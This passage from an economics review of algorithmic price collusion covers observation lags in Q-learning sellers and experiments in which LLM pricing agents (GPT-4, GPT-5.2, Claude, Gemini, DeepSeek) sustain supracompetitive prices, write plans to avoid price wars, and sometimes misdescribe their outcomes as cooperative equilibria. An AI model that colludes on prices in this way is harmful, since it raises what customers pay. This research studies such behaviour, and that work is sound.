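When demand was steady, sellers that saw only the market price earned more than those that saw each other's output, with an index of 0.90. Calvano and colleagues suggest that a smaller table may have helped. It had 555 cells instead of 3,375, so the same amount of exploration covered each cell more often. An observation lag makes the table larger.

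### What an observation lag does to the table

None of these experiments included an observation lag. The predictions below follow from the update rule, and experiments support only some of them, and only indirectly.

Suppose each seller sees prices one period late (k = 1), keeps its 225 rows, and looks up the latest pair it has seen. After a cut, the next pair to arrive comes from the period before the cut. That pair would have arrived whatever the seller had just charged, so the best value in its row is no lower after a cut than after any other price. The seller can therefore tell prices apart only by current profit. The rival may start a price war two periods after the cut, but the resulting low values are never passed back to the value of the cut. The seller chooses as if δ were 0, a case in which the sellers in the original experiment earned only modest extra profits.

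If the table also includes the seller's own recent prices, the seller can again learn what follows a price cut, because the cut is part of the next situation. Each row must hold the latest pair of prices the seller has seen and every price it has charged since. With 15 possible prices, the table needs at least 225 × 15^k rows, where k is the number of prices the seller has charged since that pair.

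| Observation lag k | Situations (rows) | Cells | Periods for 20 random visits per cell | Time at one price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 225 | 3,375 | 67,500 | 8 years |
| 1 | 3,375 | 50,625 | 1 million | 116 years |
| 2 | 50,625 | 759,375 | 15 million | 1,700 years |
| 5 | 171 million | 2.6 billion | 51 billion | 5.9 million years |

Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, gives 67,500 periods for the table without a lag, and the later rows extend the calculation. The calculation assumes that sellers choose prices at random the whole time. The true requirement may be larger, because the rival's next price can also depend on its own recent prices that the seller hasn't seen. It may also be smaller, because a seller doesn't need accurate values for situations that almost never occur.

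Calvano and colleagues' experiments with more sellers suggest how larger tables affect profits. The tables for three and four sellers have as many cells as the two-seller tables for k = 1 and k = 2, respectively. The profit index fell from 0.85 with two sellers to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Extra sellers also make collusion harder for other reasons, so a lag might lower profits by less. When the three sellers explored for longer and learned more gradually, their index rose to nearly 0.75, so about half of the fall from two sellers to three came from training that was too short for the larger table.

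Lengthening the lag without also extending exploration would cause the same problem. At k = 1, the seller would randomly visit each cell only once or twice instead of about 20 times, and Calvano and colleagues consider even four visits barely enough. With α at 0.15, the starting value would still make up about 80% of the value of a typical cell that the seller reached only by exploring.

A lag also puts more steps between a cut and its punishment. Each update passes a change in value back by one situation, and passes on only α × δ of it, or about 14%. Without a lag, the seller has to go through the cut and the price war at least twice before the war affects the value of the cut. The first time lowers a value in the situation after the cut, and the second carries part of that reduction back to the cut itself. With a lag of k periods, the seller has to go through this sequence at least k +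 2 times, and the first effect to reach the cut is about seven times smaller for each period of lag. Enough repetition would make up for this if the rival always responded the same way, but the rival is also learning and exploring.

A designer who knows the length of the lag could avoid the larger table by dividing time into interleaved games, or threads, as described in the previous section. In each period, the Q-learning seller would respond only to prices from k + 1 periods earlier. It would wait to see the result of its own price before updating, and it would use δ^(k+1) in place of δ. Its table would keep its 225 rows, and each thread would work like the original experiment with a less patient seller.

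In Calvano and colleagues' tests of different discount factors, the profit index fell smoothly as δ fell, and the decline began well before δ reached about 0.4, the level at which theory rules out the monopoly price. As a rough prediction, sellers using threads would therefore probably lose some profit at lags well below the theoretical limit of 18 unanswered periods. With the standard update and an enlarged table, they might lose much more, even at a lag of one or two periods.

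Prompt sales figures wouldn't help the standard algorithm respond sooner to a rival's price cut. The cut lowers the seller's profit at once, but the algorithm uses profit only to update a value in its table, not to choose which row to consult. It can't retaliate until the cut appears in its price data. A designer could add recent sales to the information that defines each row, but this would make the table even larger.

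Training is slow even without a lag. *Artificial Collusion*, a critique of this line of research, argues that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective. Calvano and colleagues had acknowledged the slow learning in their original paper, but noted that profits start rising long before learning is complete and that firms could train their algorithms in simulations first. To test how well such training carries over, they paired trained sellers with new partners. The profit index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

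Frick avoids the table by using neural networks, which revise their estimates for similar prices together. These sellers could reach collusive outcomes within 50,000 periods, or about six years at one price per hour. Learned punishments made a one-period cut unprofitable in 36% of simulations. In the others, a cut typically gained the seller only hundredths of a percent. Such learners would still face a lag between a cut and its punishment, but their training time would no longer depend on the number of situations in the same way.

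### Whether the price wars are really punishment

Delaying punishment should lower prices only if punishment was keeping them high, and researchers disagree about how often it does. Calvano and colleagues (2023), as summarised in *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026), distinguish genuine collusion, in which rewards and punishments sustain the high price, from spurious collusion, in which the sellers have merely failed to find a profitable price cut.

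The distinction came out of a debate with the economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes, who had found high prices among Q-learning sellers with no memory of past prices. In *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021) responded that those sellers explored mechanically, because their starting values were so high that untried prices looked better than tried ones. By contrast, sellers that explored at random learned genuine collusion.

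Chica and colleagues prove that Q-learning sellers can settle on a high price without ever testing a price cut. Suppose every value in both tables starts at zero, and both sellers happen to choose the same high price in every period of exploration. No other price has a positive value when exploration ends, so they keep charging the high price. They could get stuck at the competitive price in the same way. The proof relies on one unlikely sequence of choices, so it shows that this can happen but gives little indication of how often. Getting stuck this way is a poor explanation for the behavior of Calvano and colleagues' sellers, which try each price many times in each situation. A lag would make no difference to sellers stuck in this way, since neither changes its price.

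Sellers without memory can also keep prices high if they learn in sync and so make similar errors in estimating the value of the high price. This mechanism, described in the first section, comes from Banchio and Mantegazza's *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*. The effect disappears if the sellers explore enough, or if they update the values of all prices after every period. In Conjeaud's (2026) *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, each firm chooses its algorithm's exploration rate in advance. The firms explore more than is best for their joint profit, but in every equilibrium both still earn more than they would at the Nash price.

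Other evidence suggests that learning in step is easily disrupted. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) tested simple learners that see only their own profits. Most converged to Nash prices. High prices lasted only when all sellers ran the same version of certain algorithms, and they disappeared quickly when sellers ran different ones. A delay in seeing rivals' prices can't affect these sellers, which never use them, but a delay in profit figures might, because profits keep the sellers' estimates in step.

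*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, argues that high prices require neither threats nor a failure to optimise. In its model, the first seller uses a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run earns about as much as the best single price would have. The second seller then draws its prices from a fixed distribution and never responds to the first. If the second seller picks a profitable distribution, both sellers earn a substantial share of monopoly revenue. Some no-regret algorithms can be paired with a distribution so that neither seller would gain by switching to another algorithm.

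This result depends on the second seller committing to its distribution while the first one learns. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices become competitive when both sellers use common no-regret algorithms in a market where the cheaper seller serves everyone. Nisan and Zerah reach a similar result for the logit market. With a committed seller, late price data would slow the learner down but shouldn't change what it eventually learns, because the distribution stays the same, so high prices of this kind should survive a long lag.

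Other critics question whether the price wars in Calvano and colleagues' own experiment are punishment. Epivent and Lambin object that the sellers also start price wars after a rival raises its price. A seller that raises its price already loses profit, so its rival has no need to deter it. The original paper likewise reports that sellers punish "any move away from the agreed upon prices". Sellers may have visited unusual pairs of prices mostly while both were exploring. Against a rival that chooses at random, as an exploring seller does, the most profitable price on the grid is 1.58, close to the 1.54 that sellers charged after the forced cuts.

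Even if the response began as a habit of this sort, it still makes a price cut unprofitable, which is enough to deter one. With delayed feedback, an unusual pair of prices could still set off a price war once the sellers observed it. But the war would deter cuts only if the seller that cut its price could learn to connect the war with a price it had charged several periods earlier.

Courthoud finds in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* that when one of two colluding algorithms retrains while the other stays fixed, it learns to exploit its rival's collusive behavior. This suggests that the punishments don't deter every profitable strategy. Calvano and colleagues' calculations are consistent with this, since about half of their sessions were not in equilibrium, but the average gain available from switching strategies was very small. A lag would probably let a retrained seller gain more, because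 its rival would respond later.

The dispute over exploration bears most directly on delay. Abada and Lambin, as Chica and colleagues summarise them, attribute seemingly collusive prices to imperfect exploration. Bichler and colleagues also cite work in which Q-learning sellers that explored enough did not collude. In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, however, profits tended to be highest when sellers explored extensively and learned gradually, and more exploration also made equilibrium play more common. These findings can both be right, because Calvano and colleagues' sellers explore a lot and then stop. If a seller keeps choosing many of its prices at random, its rival has little to gain from cooperating. Frick points out that the best response to random prices can't be a collusive strategy.

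A longer lag enlarges the Q-table, so a seller with a fixed exploration schedule learns less about each situation. It could fail to learn that its rival punishes price cuts, or that an unpunished cut would be profitable. Prices might then stay above the Nash level even after punishment had disappeared. The starting values alone produce some of this effect. Calvano and colleagues set them to what each price would earn against a rival choosing at random, so two untrained sellers would both charge 1.58 and have a profit index of about 0.38. To test whether punishment still occurs with a lag of k periods, an experimenter would have to force a cut in period 1 and see how the rival's price changes from period k + 2 onwards.

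## Measuring how delay changes the prices that learning algorithms reach

An observation lag could lower prices through an incentive effect and a learning effect. The incentive effect arises because a lag postpones punishment, which makes a price cut more profitable, so a seller that recognises this may start cutting. The lag condition gives the size of this effect. The learning effect arises because a lag makes it harder for an algorithm to learn the consequences of its own prices, so it may fail to learn collusion that would have been profitable. The incentive effect should appear in any seller that values future profit, but the learning effect depends on the algorithm, and there is little reason to expect the same one in an agent that doesn't learn by trial and error.

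Two experiments from 2026 delay what learning algorithms observe, and a third changes when sellers update and how precisely they see each other's prices.

### Neural-network sellers with late prices

Murthy and Pandey trained pairs of sellers in a continuous-time version of the standard logit market. Each seller has two neural networks. One sets a price based on what the seller observes, and the other estimates the long-run profit from that price. The algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient, adjusts the first network towards prices with higher estimated long-run profit. Each run has 300 episodes of 60 time units, and the results are average prices over the last 40 episodes.

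In the baseline, both sellers reprice together every 0.5 time units. In the other conditions, each seller reprices at random moments, independently of its rival. At an update rate of 1, each seller reprices once per time unit on average. The price index was 0.69 in the baseline and 0.36 with independent repricing and no delay. When sellers saw each other's prices 0.5, 1 and 2 time units late, the index was 0.32, 0.28 and 0.30, respectively.

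All six significance tests that Murthy and Pandey report compare a condition with the simultaneous baseline. None compares delayed and undelayed sellers on the same clocks, which would isolate the effect of delay. The index differs by at most 0.08 between those two groups, with five runs per condition, and it typically varied by 0.08 to 0.10 between runs. If the runs are independent, a rough 95% interval for the difference is −0.04 to 0.20. Delay may have lowered prices, but these results are also consistent with no effect.

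The baseline differs from the other conditions in update frequency as well as simultaneity. Its sellers reprice twice as often as sellers with an update rate of 1, so each gets about 36,000 updates per run instead of 18,000. Murthy and Pandey also ran every combination of four update rates and four delays three times, which allows a fairer comparison. The table gives the price index for three of the rates, with the five-run results for a rate of 1.

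| Average updates per time unit | No delay | Delay of 0.5 | Delay of 1 | Delay of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.21 |

At a rate of 2, sellers reprice as often as in the baseline, and without delay their index is 0.40. Independent clocks still seem to account for a fall of nearly 0.3. The effect of delay is much less regular. The small rise from 0.28 to 0.30 is well within the variation between runs, and at a rate of 2 the longest delay produced the lowest prices. Both facts weaken Murthy and Pandey's suggestion that the rise may come from sellers falling back on short-sighted pricing when their data are very old.

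At the fastest rate, 5 updates per time unit, with a delay of 1, prices in two of five runs rose far above the monopoly level, to an index of more than 1.9. At those prices, sellers earn about as much as they would at the Nash price. Murthy and Pandey attribute this breakdown to unstable profit estimates, because updates came faster than the sellers could gather varied experience. The other three runs had an index of about 0.35. The average of all five is 1.03, which looks like perfect collusion, so Murthy and Pandey left this condition out of their comparisons.

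Murthy and Pandey interpret the high, steady baseline price as a sign of reward and punishment, but they never force a seller to cut its price. In their closest test, with a delay of 1, they cut demand by 60% for 10 of the 60 time units. Prices fell and stayed lower for the rest of the episode, which they interpret as a breakdown in coordination. However, the average price in these runs was slightly higher than in the runs without the shock. Profits fell by 7.5%, whereas the lost demand would have reduced them by 10% at unchanged prices. The test gives little indication of how a seller would respond to a rival's price cut.

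Under the lag condition, prices should not fall at any of these delays. The sellers discount future profit by about 5% per time unit, so a cut from the monopoly price would have to go unanswered for almost 19 time units to be profitable. At a rate of 1 and a delay of 2, the rival responds after about 3 time units on average, because it can't see the cut for 2 and then takes about 1 more to reprice. Even the slowest sellers in the table would respond after about 4. Sellers with enough training could therefore have sustained the monopoly price in every setting. Murthy and Pandey acknowledge that more training might lead to stable collusion despite the delay.

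### Current prices and average prices

Conjeaud and colleagues varied how often two Q-learning sellers reprice together, using three versions of the algorithm.

Sellers in the first version have no memory, so their tables have a single row and they cannot sustain high prices by punishing a rival's price cuts. Their profits were still well above the competitive level when they repriced together, but roughly competitive when they repriced at independent times. To show why, Conjeaud and colleagues gave two such sellers a choice between a high and a low price, let them update together 100,000 times, then switched them to independent timing. While the sellers updated together, their matching learning errors kept bringing both back to the high price at once. After the switch, a seller that raised its price did so alone, lost customers to its rival and soon lowered it again.

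In the other two versions, sellers choose a row using their own last price and a measure of the rival's price. One version uses the rival's average price since the seller's own last update, rounded to the nearest available price, and the other uses the rival's current price. Each seller has 15 possible prices, updates a million times, and applies a discount factor of 0.95 per update. The factor is the same however long the gap between updates, so a slower response does not make sellers discount future profits more.

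To detect punishment automatically, Conjeaud and colleagues forced trained sellers to cut their prices by random amounts and recorded both sellers' next 30 prices. They did the same with sellers that had updated only once. They then used dynamic time warping to measure how similar each pair of responses was. This method stretches or compresses the time axis so that a fast price war and a slow one with the same shape count as alike. A clustering program grouped similar responses without labels showing which sellers had been trained. The program scored 1 if it separated trained from untrained sellers perfectly and near 0 if it did no better than chance.

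When sellers saw the rival's current price, both the score and the profit index stayed high even when their clocks were independent. When they saw only the average, the program detected hardly any punishment unless the sellers usually updated together. With fully independent clocks, their profit index was barely above that of sellers choosing at random.

The score shows whether training produced a distinctive, shared response, but not whether that response made the cut unprofitable. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reports tests on 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers trained in the standard market without delay. After a forced price cut, prices returned to their earlier level in 99% of trials, but they also did so in 70% of trials with randomly filled tables. In 960 of the trained pairs, the rival also lowered its price after a forced price increase,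 the pattern that Epivent and Lambin had objected to. A drop followed by a recovery can therefore be a general reaction to any disturbance, and only the cutter's profits show whether it deters price cuts.

Weaker incentives don't easily explain the failure with average prices. In both versions, a seller can respond to a cut at its next update. If the sellers' clocks are independent and run at the same speed, then about half the time the rival hasn't repriced since the seller's last update, and the average equals the current price. Once sellers have settled on a steady high price, a cut lowers the average, and the seller can detect it unless rounding hides the drop, so patient sellers could still punish cuts.

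Learning to do so is harder, though. If a rival cuts from 1.93 to 1.66 between two of a seller's updates, the average can be anywhere between those prices, depending on when the cut came. The same cut can therefore lead the seller to any of about half a dozen rows in its table, and what the seller learns in each row also comes from different price changes. This makes the seller's response less consistent, so it is harder for the rival to learn what a cut costs.

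Conjeaud and colleagues' result for current prices appears to conflict with Murthy and Pandey's. Sellers in both experiments had independent clocks and no observation lag, but profits stayed high in Conjeaud and colleagues' experiment while prices fell sharply in Murthy and Pandey's. Part of the gap arises because one index measures profits and the other measures prices. Murthy and Pandey's price index fell from 0.69 to 0.36, which would be a fall from about 0.88 to about 0.54 in profits. The experiments also used different algorithms, and Conjeaud and colleagues trained each seller over 50 times longer. Frick's neural-network sellers took up to 50,000 periods to reach collusive outcomes even without a delay. Training Murthy and Pandey's sellers for longer would show whether independent clocks prevent collusion among neural networks or only slow it down.

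### An observation lag in Q-learning

Tadigotla (2026), in *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?*, imposed a pure observation lag on Q-learning sellers. In each period, a seller sees its rival's price from either one period earlier (k = 0) or four periods earlier (k = 3). Tadigotla combined each lag with repricing every period or every third period, constant or falling costs, and identical sellers or sellers that differ in both quality and cost. Each of the 16 combinations has 60 simulated markets, with a discount factor of 0.95 per period. Tadigotla measured the sellers' joint profit and the customers' surplus, the value customers get beyond what they pay.

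| Sellers | Costs | Periods between price changes | Joint profit, k = 0 | Joint profit, k = 3 | Customers' surplus, k = 0 | Customers' surplus, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Constant | 1 | 0.551 | 0.542 | 0.549 | 0.566 |
| Identical | Constant | 3 | 0.551 | 0.548 | 0.539 | 0.539 |
| Identical | Falling | 1 | 0.716 | 0.718 | 0.677 | 0.668 |
| Identical | Falling | 3 | 0.702 | 0.707 | 0.680 | 0.671 |
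| Unequal | Constant | 1 | 0.658 | 0.627 | 0.597 | 0.633 |
| Unequal | Constant | 3 | 0.664 | 0.630 | 0.575 | 0.614 |
| Unequal | Falling | 1 | 0.818 | 0.779 | 0.695 | 0.739 |
| Unequal | Falling | 3 | 0.779 | 0.772 | 0.735 | 0.729 |

The first row is closest to the standard market. Its joint profits correspond to a profit index of about 0.40 without the lag and 0.36 with it, calculated from the Nash and monopoly prices on Tadigotla's price grid. The difference in consumer surplus is small enough to be due to chance. Among identical sellers with falling costs, if anything, the lag slightly raised profits.

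The lag had a larger effect among unequal sellers. In three of the four comparisons, it lowered joint profit by about 5% and raised customers' surplus by 0.036 to 0.044, or roughly three standard errors. These differences deserve a follow-up, but Tadigotla had planned to test whether the effect of the lag depends on how often sellers reprice. For identical sellers with falling costs, the estimated difference in the lag's effect between the two repricing speeds was almost exactly zero, with a 95% interval from −0.040 to 0.039. This doesn't establish whether the lag matters overall, because a lag with the same large effect at both speeds would also give an estimate of zero.

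The small effect among identical sellers fits the lag condition, since a cut goes unanswered for only four to six periods, but it doesn't show that sellers still punished cuts despite the lag. Each row of a seller's table contains the seller's latest price, its rival's old price and the current cost level, but not the seller's earlier prices. The update rule therefore can't directly link a price war to the cut that caused it, so collusion that depended on learning this link should have weakened considerably.

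The simplest explanation is that punishment wasn't supporting much of the high price to begin with. Tadigotla trained the sellers for 150,000 periods, less than a fifth of what Calvano and colleagues' sellers needed to settle, so Tadigotla's sellers had probably learned less collusion for a delay to disrupt. The experiment didn't include a forced price cut, so it can't confirm this explanation, and Tadigotla doesn't claim that the high prices were collusive.

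### Weaker incentives or harder learning

Making learning harder can by itself lower prices as much as anything else in these experiments. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso varied the number of available prices while keeping the price range and training length the same. The price index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.23 with 200, even though the incentive to collude was nearly the same throughout because the market and the sellers' patience hadn't changed. With 50 prices, a table has 125,000 cells, more than a one-period lag requires and fewer than a two-period lag does. The comparison is only approximate because a finer grid also lets sellers undercut each other in smaller steps, but it suggests that a short lag could roughly halve the index just by enlarging the table.

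Murthy and Pandey's results are weak evidence in the same direction. A delay of 2 time units reduces the weight on later profit by about 10% whether sellers reprice often or rarely, so an incentive effect should be similar at every update rate. A learning effect should grow with the update rate, because sellers make more decisions between a price cut and its consequences. Going from no delay to a delay of 2 lowered the index by 0.03, 0.06 and 0.19 at rates of 0.5, 1 and 2. With so few runs, this pattern could easily be due to chance.

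Q-learning sellers do respond to incentives in some settings. Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, studied sellers that could see whether demand was high or low. Collusion theory predicts that moderately patient sellers will lower prices when demand is high, because undercutting rivals is most tempting when there are many customers to win. Ye's sellers did this at medium discount factors but kept prices constant at high discount factors.

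But incentive calculations can also predict the wrong direction for an effect. In *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (Wang and Ye, 2026), an intermediary either tells sellers the level of demand in each period or tells them nothing. In theory, hiding demand helps less patient sellers collude, because they can't tell when a price cut would be most profitable. More patient sellers should earn more when they know demand, because they can adjust their prices to it. With Q-learning sellers, hiding demand instead raised profits for more patient sellers (those with higher discount factors) and lowered them for less patient ones, under both linear and logit demand.

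Revealing demand also quadruples the number of rows in these sellers' tables, from 121 to 484, which may help explain why it hurt the patient sellers but not the result for impatient ones. Still, the reversal is a reason not to rely on the lag condition alone to infer how late information affects a learning algorithm.

The two effects are also hard to separate, because an incentive affects a Q-learning seller only once the seller has discovered it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the most profitable strategy against each trained seller, assuming that the seller kept following its table. A single-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, but the best strategy raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average. In five pairs trained until their choices settled, it still raised profit by 10.4%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso explain that Calvano and colleagues reported a much smaller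 gain, 0.2%, because that study considered only a single departure from the usual path, not a whole new strategy.

Many of these sellers were therefore keeping prices high even though they could have profited by undercutting their rival. A lag would make undercutting even more profitable, but prices wouldn't fall if the sellers never learned this. Weaker punishment should matter most when sellers keep exploring or retrain after the lag begins.

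An experimenter could separate the two effects by lowering the discount factor without adding a lag, which weakens the incentive to collude but leaves the table unchanged. Sellers with δ = 0.86 and no lag have about the same incentive to cut their prices as sellers with δ = 0.95 and a two-period lag, because 0.95³ is about 0.86. If both groups reach similar prices, the weaker incentive explains the fall in prices. If the lagged sellers charge much less, the rest of the fall comes from learning.

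The opposite approach is to keep the lag but make learning easier. *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback* (Lee, Kim and Han, 2026) presents a method that treats two histories as the same situation if they imply the same thing about the present. When the environment responds predictably, the algorithm has no more situations to learn about than it would without a delay, and the amount of experience it needs is of the same order. A pricing algorithm could use its rival's last known price and its own prices since then to work out what the rival is charging now. This would work well only once the rival had stopped experimenting, and Lee and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, not competing sellers. If prices rose again with such a method despite the lag, the earlier fall must have happened because the lag made learning harder.

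A third test needs no new training. The experimenter would freeze the tables of sellers trained without a lag and feed each one its rival's prices k periods late. Repeating Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's calculation would then show how much more a rival could gain by undercutting them than it could without the lag. Any increase would be a change in incentives, because neither seller is learning. Letting one seller resume learning would show whether it finds that gain, and how long it takes.

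## How LLM pricing agents come to charge high prices

The text used to train large language models covers pricing, competition and price wars, so an LLM pricing agent can charge a high price from the first period. A Q-learning seller needs hundreds of thousands of periods to learn to do so. An observation lag therefore can't lower an LLM agent's prices by enlarging a Q-table or leaving its training unfinished. Whether a lag lowers them in some other way depends on why the agent charges high prices.

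### What happens in one period

Most later experiments copy the design of Fish and colleagues described in the first section. In each period, the model receives a prompt (the text sent to it) containing a table of the market's recent history and the model's own notes. The notes are in two files, one for plans about which prices to test next and the other for insights about pricing. Before setting a price, the model writes a new version of each file to replace the old one, so it loses any insight it doesn't copy forward.

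These notes helped the model set prices even though the table in its prompt already contained the history. In a test with a single seller, GPT-4 settled on the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it kept its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the program erased both notes files after every period. The record of prices and profits was the same length in both cases.

### Two instructions and two price levels

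In their main experiment, run in December 2023 and January 2024, Fish and colleagues placed two GPT-4 agents in the standard market for 300 periods. They compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs each. Both make long-run profit the top priority and encourage the agent to explore. The first, the "profit wording", also includes the instruction that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second, the "undercutting wording", suggests trying risky or aggressive options and states that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

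Both wordings led to supracompetitive prices over the last 50 periods. With the undercutting wording, the average price was 1.69, about halfway between the Nash and monopoly prices. With the profit wording, prices were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits were close to the monopoly level. The agents already knew what the undercutting wording told them. When Fish and colleagues asked whether pricing below a competitor usually sells more, agents with either wording said yes in all 20 trials.

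When the two sellers had different prompt wordings, both still charged more than the Nash price, but the seller with the undercutting wording charged less and earned more. Prices also stayed high when demand was random and when the products differed in quality. In a 2025 talk, Fish and colleagues said that prices stayed high when an LLM agent faced a Q-learning seller, too.

To see whether the agents responded to each other, Fish and colleagues estimated how each agent's price in periods 101 to 300 depended on both sellers' previous prices. When a rival's price was 0.10 lower, the agent's price in the next period was 0.010 lower with the profit wording, but only 0.002 lower with the undercutting wording. The agents also tended to stay near their own last price, so a response faded gradually over several periods. Fish and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with a scheme of rewards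 and punishments.

This is weak evidence of punishment, though. Tran and Yu calculated that a seller that cares only about current profit would match 29% to 44% of a rival's price cut. The estimates for the profit wording imply that GPT-4 matched about 10% at first and about 20% if the rival's price stayed low, so on average it responded less than a seller in ordinary competition would. These averages mostly reflect small everyday price changes, and researchers can only learn whether the agents respond more strongly to a large cut by forcing one.

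### Plans to avoid price wars

Deterrence depends on what a seller expects its rival to do, and an LLM agent's notes offer some evidence of what it expects. Fish and colleagues split the agents' plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. By an automatic measure of meaning, 221 of these were closer to avoiding a price war than to starting one. Agents with the profit wording wrote 60% of those 221 sentences.

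To test whether such sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues reset each run to an early period, between the 2nd and 13th, and replaced one agent's plans with a sentence such as "avoid drastic drops in our price to prevent a price war". They also erased its insights, in case these contradicted the new plan. Over 3,024 trials, the agent's next price was 0.039 higher on average than in the original run. The effect was larger with the undercutting wording (0.058) than with the profit wording (0.020), which suggests the profit wording already inclined the model to avoid price wars.

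Erasing the insights could account for some of this rise. In another 4,032 trials, Fish and colleagues also erased the insights but inserted plans to undercut the rival, and prices fell by 0.038. Since the insights were erased in both sets of trials, the gap of 0.077 between them must come from the inserted sentences. Written plans therefore influence the price, and concern about price wars raises it. But a rise of 0.039 is less than a tenth of the distance from the Nash price to the monopoly price, so most of the high price probably has other causes.

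In an experiment more directly relevant to delay, Fish and colleagues changed the undercutting wording to tell the agent that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later". Impatience should make a price cut more attractive, just as a longer lag does. But the average price over 12 runs was 1.685, almost the same as without the change, and the agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, made the model give it more attention.

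This doesn't establish that LLM agents ignore incentives over time. The new instruction doesn't include a discount rate, and a seller with δ = 0.9 also prefers profit sooner. Without a lag, any δ above 0.39 can sustain the monopoly price, so a rational seller could follow the instruction and still charge 1.92.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) did find an effect from a more extreme instruction. It paired a patient LLM agent (δ = 0.95) with one told to maximise only immediate profit (δ = 0). The patient agent wrote about "avoiding price wars with the opponent", the impatient one planned to undercut, and high prices became harder to sustain. LLM agents can therefore respond to how much the future matters when the prompt states it clearly. A lag of a few periods is a much subtler change, equivalent at k = 5 to lowering δ from 0.95 to about 0.74, and a model would have to work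 this out for itself.

### What newer models do

GPT-4 is now mainly of historical interest. The newer GPT-5.2 still charges high prices, but often without earning high profits. In February 2026, two months after its release, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the profit wording and a high level of reasoning. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72. Average profits correspond to a profit index of 0.43. If every seller had charged 1.79, the index would have been about 0.89, so prices must have varied widely between runs or between sellers. Tran and Yu followed the same protocol with GPT-5.2 and found an average price index of 1.23 but a profit index of only 0.27. Only two of their eight sessions ended with cartel-like outcomes.

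Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the comparison of the two wordings with DeepSeek-V3.1. Over seven runs for each wording, the average price in the standard currency unit was 1.73 with the profit wording and 1.40, slightly below the Nash price, with the undercutting wording. Changing the wording can therefore move some models from clearly supracompetitive prices to competitive ones. If an experiment on delay also changes the instructions, researchers could easily mistake the effect of the wording for the effect of the delay.

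Garra's agents followed each other's prices more closely than GPT-4 had. The estimates imply that an agent eventually matches about 95% of a lasting change in its rival's price, but takes about eight periods to get halfway there with the profit wording and about four with the undercutting wording. Agents with the undercutting wording responded faster but charged less, so responsiveness alone doesn't explain high prices. If an agent already takes eight periods to get halfway, an extra lag of one or two periods may not change much. Garra cautions that many prices had already stopped moving by the time these data begin, which would make the agents look slower than they are.

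Agents don't need a long history to charge high prices either. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models in markets with two and three sellers. In each period, an agent saw only its own last price, its competitors' last prices and its total profit so far. GPT-5 charged more than the Nash price in both markets. By a measure based on profits, all three commercial models tested remained collusive with three sellers. Lee and Park also compared what the models wrote with the factors that statistically predicted their prices. The most collusive model reported its cooperative intent accurately but described the causes of its prices poorly. Similarly, an agent that writes about price wars may be sincere even if what it writes doesn't explain its prices.

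### Four sellers and four models

*Who Leads and Who Collects* studied markets with four sellers, using the cheapest models from the Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek families, with reasoning set as low as each allowed. The agents saw the last 20 periods and wrote themselves a plan and an insight of up to 40 words each. The Nash price in this market is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Each combination of models had 20 runs of 200 periods. The table gives the results when all four sellers used the same model.

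| Model | Profit index | Price index | Runs near monopoly profit | Runs priced far above monopoly | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.79 | 0.80 | 17 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 1.33 | 16 | 4 | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.24 | 5 | 0 | 14 |
| GPT | −0.15 | 1.78 | 4 | 14 | 0 |

The GPT sellers earned low profits because many customers stopped buying, not because the sellers competed. Their prices had drifted, usually to between 2.8 and 3.2. In the four Gemini runs with prices far above the monopoly price, by contrast, the sellers never moved from their opening price, which was exactly 3.00 for every Gemini seller in the study. Each seller in these runs earned less than half its Nash profit, yet the agents described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

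Every Claude seller opened at 2.50. In most runs, Claude and Gemini sellers lowered their opening prices in response to cheaper rivals, then almost stopped changing them after about 30 periods. During the first 30 periods, both models cut their prices just over half the time when a rival had just undercut them. Later, Gemini did so only 22% of the time and Claude 18%. The prices they settled at therefore seem to depend more on where they started and when they stopped adjusting than on retaliation.

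Mixing models changed prices and who gained from them. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers had a profit index of 0.92, higher than in either model's single-model markets. Two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers reached 0.73, well above the 0.48 average of those two models' single-model markets. Two Claude and two DeepSeek sellers reached only 0.33, and a market with one seller of each model reached just 0.02. Given the number of comparisons, most of these differences from single-model markets could be due to chance, but the drop in the fully mixed market is better supported. GPT sellers usually kept a market from settling. Only 11 of 100 runs with them settled, compared with 102 of 120 without them.

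Gemini led prices up but gained less from this than its partners did. In markets shared with DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and had a profit index of 0.59, while the DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79 and had an index of 0.87. DeepSeek kept this advantage because Gemini rarely responded to being undercut. Claude also earned slightly more than Gemini when the two shared a market, and all three earned more than GPT.

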